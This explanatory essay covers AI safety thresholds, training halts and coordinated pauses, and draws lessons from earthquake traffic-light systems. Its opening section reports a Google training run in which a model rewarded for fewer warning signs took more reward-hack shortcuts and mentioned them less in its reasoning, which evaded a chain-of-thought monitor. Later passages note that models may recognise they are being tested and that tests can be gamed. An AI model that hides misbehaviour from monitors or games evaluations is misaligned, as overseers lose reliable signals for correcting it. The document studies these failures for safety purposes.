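In October 2026 Google described a training run in which training on a warning signal made it less reliable. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work. Models often mention these shortcuts in their written reasoning, where a monitor can find them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explained that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well.

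Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but the model did not take fewer of them. According to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng, answer features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The arithmetic shows how misleading the signal became. The number of shortcuts that a monitor can find by reading the reasoning is

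visible shortcuts = all shortcuts × share mentioned

Take 100 shortcuts at the start and, assuming that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would show a 10% improvement, even though total shortcuts rose by a quarter and unmentioned ones quadrupled. A cruder monitor that searched for suspicious words would show a 61% improvement, because the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by that much.

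In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. But each result comes from a single run, and the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Dragan and Popa cited the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

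Whenever training rewards a model for producing fewer warning signs, the model can get the same reward by misbehaving less or by showing its misbehavior less. It can learn to show less without intending to hide anything.

A developer can avoid this by using the signal to investigate and fix the cause, never as a training target. Some risk remains, because choosing between versions of a model can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose a test misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If a developer retrains the model five times without fixing the fault, and tests each version independently, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The more often a developer retrains and retests, the weaker the evidence from a pass on that test, unless the developer keeps other tests in reserve for the final version.

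### What can continue after a training halt

Even a timely and correct decision to stop training would leave other sources of progress and harm untouched. The evidence for them is uneven:

| What can continue | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Better prompting and tools | Informal estimate by one company |
| Further training of existing models | Measured in past models |
| Internal use, including for AI research | Estimated, with most of the evidence secret |
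| Theft or copying | Conjecture about how often and how much |
| Algorithmic progress at other developers | Measured for the past, with a very wide range |

Better prompting and tools don't require a new model, so they could continue to improve AI capabilities during a halt. Anthropic estimates that improvements to finished models are worth a tripling of effective compute each year, but this includes fine-tuning, which a strict halt would forbid. The yearly gain under a strict halt would therefore be less than threefold, though nobody appears to have measured it separately.

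Further training after pretraining is better documented, and a limit on perplexity would miss it, as Kaplan objected. On Ho and colleagues' scale, which combines 38 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and its o3 scores 2.51. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the gain of 0.74 equals about 16 months of ordinary progress, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. A halt on new pretraining alone would have allowed nearly all of that gain.

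Internal use matters most if the halted company's models can speed up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

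Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list what was missing. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regularly publishing three measurements: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also promises to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. During a halt, the figures on computing power and on AI's share of research could show whether work had stopped or had only moved to projects the halt did not cover.

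Theft and copying are the least certain. Someone who stole a model before a halt could keep using and training it, because the halt would not bind them. A competitor could also train its own model on the outputs of a model that is still on sale. Both are plausible, but there is no good public estimate of how likely they are or how much ability they would pass on.

Progress also continues at other developers. Ho and colleagues define algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. They assume that

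C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with computing power, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

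e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

On this estimate, after a six-month halt, another developer could match the halted company's model with about 40% of the original computing power. A limit on computing power would become less effective at the same rate, because after a year of better methods, a training run using one-sixth of the limit could produce a model that had once needed all of it. Even with computing power held fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the usual pace.

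The plausible range around the sixfold estimate runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because the Llama families give different values of k. One family alone gives fourfold and another twentyfold. The estimate also comes from years in which every leading company was training freely. Methods would probably improve more slowly if many companies stopped at once, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. If only one stopped, the sixfold figure would overstate how fast the others could improve, to the extent that the missing company had contributed to it.

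Harm, like progress, can continue after a halt. Models already in use stay in use unless the halt covers them, and some damage may have happened unnoticed before the halt. When OpenAI paused part of its training that summer after the Hugging Face incident, it did not yet know that the Medicare breach had happened.

### Does ability grow gradually or in jumps?

A threshold gives useful warning only if models approach it in steps small enough for tests to catch. Their abilities could instead jump from well below the threshold to well above it between one test and the next. Abilities could also grow smoothly but accelerate, so that a testing schedule that was once frequent enough becomes too infrequent.

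The evidence that AI progress has accelerated is moderate. A straight line fits the frontier fairly well on Ho and colleagues' scale, but a line with one bend suggests that progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the doubling they had chosen as their criterion. They connect the faster progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the earlier trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of time horizons by Kwa and colleagues, in which the doubling time seemed to fall from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration of about 1.75 times. The two results support each other only partly, because they cover many of the same models.

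Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data. It took two to three months to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. When there was no acceleration at all, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Suppose that an observer thinks a doubling is as likely as not. An alarm from this method should raise that probability to at most

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38) ≈ 72%

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. An eightfold acceleration took about as long to detect as a doubling.

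The 2026 evidence is mixed. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and continues the earlier trend, progress there is about four times as fast as it was at the frontier before April 2024. Google's safety report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. The companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times includes the doubling that Anthropic's policy has used as one of its thresholds since July, so the estimate alone can't show whether the company has crossed it.

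Researchers disagree more about jumps. Early studies of language models reported "emergent" abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets credit only when every step is right, its score is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power:

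| Accuracy per step | Whole task correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises gradually, but the score for the whole task shoots up. Giving partial credit makes the jump disappear.

The same doubt applies to time horizons. Opus 4.6 seemed to be far ahead of earlier models, but METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Understanding AI concluded that the model was clearly better but that nobody could say by how much, so it was unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real. When METR changed its test set in January 2026, its estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

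A jump that depends on the scoring can still be dangerous. Someone trying to build a weapon or break into a protected network may need every step to work, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for them. A model could improve steadily for years and still become dangerous within a few months. But a developer that scores each step can see the steady improvement, which in the table above is visible at 80% and 90%, when the model still fails almost every complete task. A threshold based on partial credit would therefore give earlier warning than one based on complete success. It would also give more false alarms, since some models that do well on most steps may never manage the last one.

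## Which earthquake lessons apply to AI pauses

Seismologists can roughly estimate how much larger earthquakes will get after injection stops because they have data from dozens of completed sequences. AI developers have made only a few short pauses and have no comparable record of what followed. Five lessons from injection projects may still help them, but these are inferences from one field to another, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI.

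### Stop well before the harm

A red light set at the level of harm comes on too late if the measured quantity keeps rising afterward. The case for a safety margin depends on three premises: the quantity will rise further, someone can estimate by how much, and the level of harm is known on the same scale. All three are roughly true of hydraulic fracturing, which is how seismologists arrived at a margin of 2 to 2.5 magnitude units.

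For AI, the first premise holds for a different reason. Pressure spreads underground by itself after the pumps stop, but a model doesn't become more capable by itself after training stops. The rise comes earlier, while testers wait for the next round of tests, managers decide what the results mean and staff shut down the training runs. If an ability doubles every D months, and detection and response together take L months, the ability grows in that time by a factor of

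2^(L/D)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a recent value for D. Jaffe and Sherburn had 20 AI models choose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run on eight AI research tasks, and compared how much computing time the models and the best human expert needed to reach the same result. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. With D = 3 and L = 6, the growth is 2^(6/3), or fourfold, so a developer that wants to halt before this ability reaches a certain level would have to set its threshold at a quarter of that level.

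The six months are an assumption. They could consist of three months between tests, two to interpret the results and one to halt the work. The doubling time is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, and the margin depends heavily on it:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 11.5-fold |
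| 3.0 months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 5.0 months | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

Anthropic's first policy aimed for a similar margin on a different scale, with its sixfold buffer in effective compute.

A developer has one advantage over an injection operator: it can shorten L, while the operator can do little to speed up pressure changes in the rock. If the developer responds in three months instead of six, the necessary margin falls from fourfold to twofold.

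The third premise is the weak one, because nobody knows at what level of ability serious harm begins, so nobody can calculate a quarter of that level. A developer could instead measure the margin from the highest level of ability at which it has shown that its safeguards work, since it can test that. This would stop a model from outgrowing its safeguards before anyone noticed, but it would not protect against a danger that the safeguards were never designed for.

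### Why fourfold growth may not mean four times the risk

TasteVal's efficiency figure measures how quickly a model reaches a given result. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, growth over six months is only 1.3-fold, and a fourfold margin would be three times as wide as needed. The two measures can differ this much if results improve slowly late in a run, because a slightly better model could then match the expert's final result in far less time.

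Unlike most real research, each task also needed only a single chip and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. A constant handicap of that size would set models back by only three months if their efficiency doubles every three months.

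Progress could slow if further gains require original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either, so this doesn't show that the models were behind the experts.

Faster experiments may not speed up research overall by the same amount. METR (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that one of its models had led staff to merge eight times as much code. Self-reported estimates of productivity gains were much lower, about fourfold in one source and twofold in another, and both came with strong warnings to interpret them cautiously.

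Faster research is not a harm in itself. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious actors would use a model, how capable and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. If risk is proportional to ability raised to the power a, a fourfold increase in ability multiplies risk by 4^a, which is 2 if a is one half and 16 if a is 2. Nobody has measured a, and it could be well above 1 for an attack in which many steps must all succeed.

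The efficiency figure could also be too low. Jaffe and Sherburn made only limited efforts to improve the models' performance, and the leading model cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

### Leave more room between warnings

An amber light is useful only if earthquakes usually reach amber before they reach red. *Seismic Monitoring for CO2 Sequestration* (Eisner, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) lists amber and red lights half a magnitude unit apart in Oklahoma, as they were in Britain, and two units apart in Alberta. At b = 1, the first earthquake to reach amber has a 32% chance of also reaching red when the gap is half a unit, and a 1% chance when it is two units.

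At least one AI framework also uses traffic-light colours. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published it in July 2025, with yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

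The gap between the yellow and red lines has to be wider than the step from one tested model to the next, which can be large. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.14 times the expert's efficiency and Claude Opus 5.0 had 1.12 times, an eightfold increase. If the yellow line were at half the level of the red, one model could be far below yellow and the next far above red.

Unlike an injection operator, a developer can make the steps smaller by testing intermediate models, such as Opus 4.8, or partly trained versions. The European Union's Code of Practice makes use of this. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers set "trigger points" for lighter tests, based on measures such as training compute, stage of development and user access. Someone could therefore argue that frequent testing makes wide gaps unnecessary, and that they only cause more false alarms.

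Frequent testing allows a narrower gap, but it can't prevent jumps that come from using a finished model differently. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% without retraining, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. The gap should cover the largest plausible gain between two tests, including gains from better elicitation.

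### Agree in advance how thresholds can change

The first thresholds in a new field will probably be wrong and need revising. Anyone who revises them while a project is waiting has a reason to loosen them. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that a risk was acceptable. The need for revision and the incentive to loosen are together a reason to fix, before the project begins, a rule for how evidence will move the threshold. Schultz and colleagues tried out such a rule on Preston New Road's second well, with an adaptive red light that came down automatically as more of the earthquakes occurred after pumping.

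The growth formula could serve as a rule of this kind for AI. The developer would re-estimate D after each new model and reset the margin to 2^(L/D). Before December 2025, TasteVal efficiency doubled every 14 months, so the margin for a six-month delay would have been 1.35-fold. When the doubling time fell to three months, the margin would have widened to fourfold and the threshold would have dropped by about two-thirds, without anyone having to argue for the change. But the drop would have come late, because a new trend becomes visible only after several more models have come out.

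Critics of fixed rules can reply that nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter. AI tests go out of date within months, and a rule tied to an obsolete test would be worse than relying on judgment. Adaptive traffic lights were invented for managing earthquakes, and even there the Clean Air Task Force says their accuracy needs more research.

But a rule can allow a threshold to be revised and still fix who may change it and in which direction. It could let a developer tighten a threshold at once, but require outside approval to loosen one, and forbid loosening while a model that has reached the threshold awaits a decision. This would delay some justified loosening, but the delay is worth accepting because companies are under constant pressure to loosen their limits. Anthropic revised its policy four times in five months in 2026, and such a rule would not have delayed any of the tightening.

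### Give outsiders the data and the power to stop

A developer loses money when it stops work, and it usually sees the warning signs first. If both are true, outsiders need the data as well as the authority to act, because either one alone can be insufficient. At Strasbourg, the prefect had the authority to order a stop and used it. At Pohang, the agencies overseeing the project did not know it had caused the April earthquake.

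New laws give outsiders some of the data. Zhang and colleagues list the deadlines for reporting AI incidents:

| Jurisdiction | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

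A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, because most of that time passed before the company discovered the breach. Reporting an incident also doesn't give anyone the power to halt the work that caused it.

Outside access has dangers of its own. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) warned that auditors are unlikely to have a leading developer's security resources, so a company's secrets might be easier to steal from them. Some tests deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour and could do harm if run carelessly. An authority can also misuse its power or use it without explanation. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it was unclear what had triggered the order.

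These are reasons to limit outsiders' power, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the developer alone. Evaluators could work inside the company, where the model weights are already protected, and report directly to a regulator. The regulator could have the power to order a short halt on stated grounds, but would then have to publish its reasons or let the work resume. Britain's experience suggests this would not be enough by itself. The regulator there received the earthquake data and could stop Cuadrilla, but its own rules allowed the company to restart.

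### Define what ends a pause

A pause makes a site safer only if the hazard fades during it. Verdon and Bommer conclude from Preston New Road and Pohang that a fault can remain easy to reactivate long after injection has stopped. When injection resumed, magnitudes continued from their earlier level rather than starting again from a low one.

The hazard from an AI model fades even less during a pause, because a stored model stays just as capable. A pause therefore helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers contain the model, find out why it failed its tests, make it safer and put controls on its use.

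They also suggest making the standard for resuming stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. If one test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two such tests that fail independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. Repeating the same test would help much less, because it would probably miss the ability for the same reason.

A strict criterion for ending a pause might discourage companies from starting one. Managers who fear that a pause will never end have an incentive to interpret an unclear result as harmless. The criterion should therefore offer more than one way to end a pause. The developer could show that the model lacks the ability, show that safeguards hold against it, or abandon that model and continue with others. The criterion could also require an outside reviewer to decide by a set date. These measures make an endless pause less likely,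 but they can't fully remove the incentive, because the right decision will sometimes be to abandon an expensive model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Seismologists can estimate the odds of a large earthquake from many small ones because the Gutenberg-Richter relation links how often each size occurs. An earthquake regulator can therefore look for the safety margin that keeps the chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake at 1%. No similar law links small AI incidents to catastrophes, and there is no set of completed cases showing how often crossing a threshold led to harm, so a safety margin for AI can be based only on how fast abilities grow.

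At a session that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held during the 2025 AI Action Summit, some participants doubted that AI could copy the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power, because frontier AI systems are new, constantly changing and useful for almost anything, with few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its industry began to discuss thresholds. That is a reason to start discussing thresholds for AI now, but there is still little incident data to base them on.

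Seismologists can also monitor a fault for years without making its small earthquakes less informative, whereas an AI threshold can become less reliable through use. A developer may train its models to pass a test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Alaga and Schuett propose private test sets, partly secret methods and long tests that involve people, all of which make tests harder to game. Developers still have to replace their tests as well as recalculate their margins.

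Shutting a well removes the source of pressure there, whatever happens at other wells. When one AI company pauses, its rivals may continue, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its general promise to pause. A six-month pause would erase a six-month lead if the next company kept working at the same pace. The first four lessons can still help a company decide when to pause, but pausing will achieve less than shutting a well does.

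Earthquakes and AI also differ in what causes harm after a stop. Trailing earthquakes come from pressure and stress already in the rock, and they usually become rarer in a predictable way. Late AI harm might come from someone who stole the model, from a user of a model still on sale, or from an incident that nobody has noticed yet. It won't necessarily become less likely with time, since people may find better ways to use the same model. However, a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers almost immediately, which is faster than any operator can remove the pressure from a fault.

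These differences weaken the first two lessons most, because they depend on numbers. The other three depend mainly on people's incentives, which are much the same in both fields. Someone who loses money by stopping should not be the only one to interpret the warning, change the limit or declare the danger over.

### Pausing together

If competition is the obstacle to pausing, developers could agree to stop at the same time. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities would stop developing and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. The other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. They would all resume only after reaching a safety threshold.

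They describe four versions:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Law | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett considered the mutual auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, and thought the law should eventually require pauses. Either version would put the data and the decision outside the project, in line with the fourth earthquake lesson. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

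An agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law in the United States and the European Union. Companies could reduce that risk by communicating through an auditor or regulator, or by each promising to stop without discussing it with the others. An agreement would also be hard to enforce, because a company can break a contract and pay the penalty.

A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a company that is behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would discourage this with open testing and protection for whistleblowers. Like a limit on perplexity, a pause would create an overhang of unused methods. Restricting capability research would reduce this overhang, but some safety research also makes models more capable.

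Developers outside the scheme would also catch up during a pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett expected any American pause to be too short for Chinese companies to gain much, and thought export controls on chips would slow them down. Their argument is less reassuring now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. A pause of a few weeks would still change little, but one long enough to solve a hard safety problem might let Chinese companies gain significant ground.

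### Setting the limit in terms of risk

A limit on risk would address a different weakness, the lack of a known connection between test scores and harm. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These three levels resemble a traffic light's, but they are based directly on the risk of harm. Grigoratos, Schultz and colleagues have proposed a similar protocol for induced earthquakes, which uses scenario earthquakes to set risk limits in advance and is meant for any industry or region.

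For AI, such limits would put different dangers on one scale. A company's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may currently allow very different amounts of harm without anyone intending it.

The risk is hard to estimate. Suppose a regulator wanted to show from experience alone that a type of AI model had less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs in n independent model-years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance is about 3/n, so the regulator would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. But AI models usually go out of date within a year or two. Estimates will therefore have to come from expert judgment and from analysis of how harm might occur, and a company can bias these estimates downwards. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different outside assessors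 estimate each step towards the harm.

Two choices about what to count could also weaken a risk limit. A limit on the harm expected within 12 months would leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop, just as a short monitoring period can miss a trailing earthquake. If companies count only the risk they add to what their competitors are expected to cause, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

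For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions about a particular model but not determine them. That is reasonable while risk estimates are poor, but it means a risk limit can't yet settle a dispute between a company that wants to continue and a regulator that wants it to stop.

### The cost of false alarms

Every safety margin causes some unnecessary stops. If a regulator sets the red light two magnitude units below the magnitude that causes harm, then at b = 1 only about one in 100 of the earthquakes that reach the red light will be large enough to cause it. Most stops will look excessive to the operator, and a successful stop looks the same as a false alarm because nothing happens after either. Regulators can compare many wells over the years, but AI developers have made too few stops for a similar comparison.

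A false alarm at a well usually affects only one project at one company, while a pause on a leading AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars and delay useful work by its customers. Repeated false alarms might also lead people to ignore a justified one. Alaga and Schuett expected their scheme to make this "wolf cries" problem more likely.

Coordination multiplies the false alarms. Suppose that six developers each test one safe model, and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one of them sets off a pause for everybody is

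1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

With four rounds of testing a year, it rises to about 71%. A scheme that stopped all work after a single failed test would probably be abandoned within its first year.

Under Helsinki's traffic-light system, an amber alert hardly delayed the work, so a false alarm did little harm. AI developers could likewise respond to a first warning with extra tests and tighter security, and require a second, independent result before a disruptive halt. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, requiring both cuts the chance of a false halt from 5% to 0.25%. But the second test takes time, and if the ability doubles every three months, the margin has to cover another 26% of growth for each extra month.
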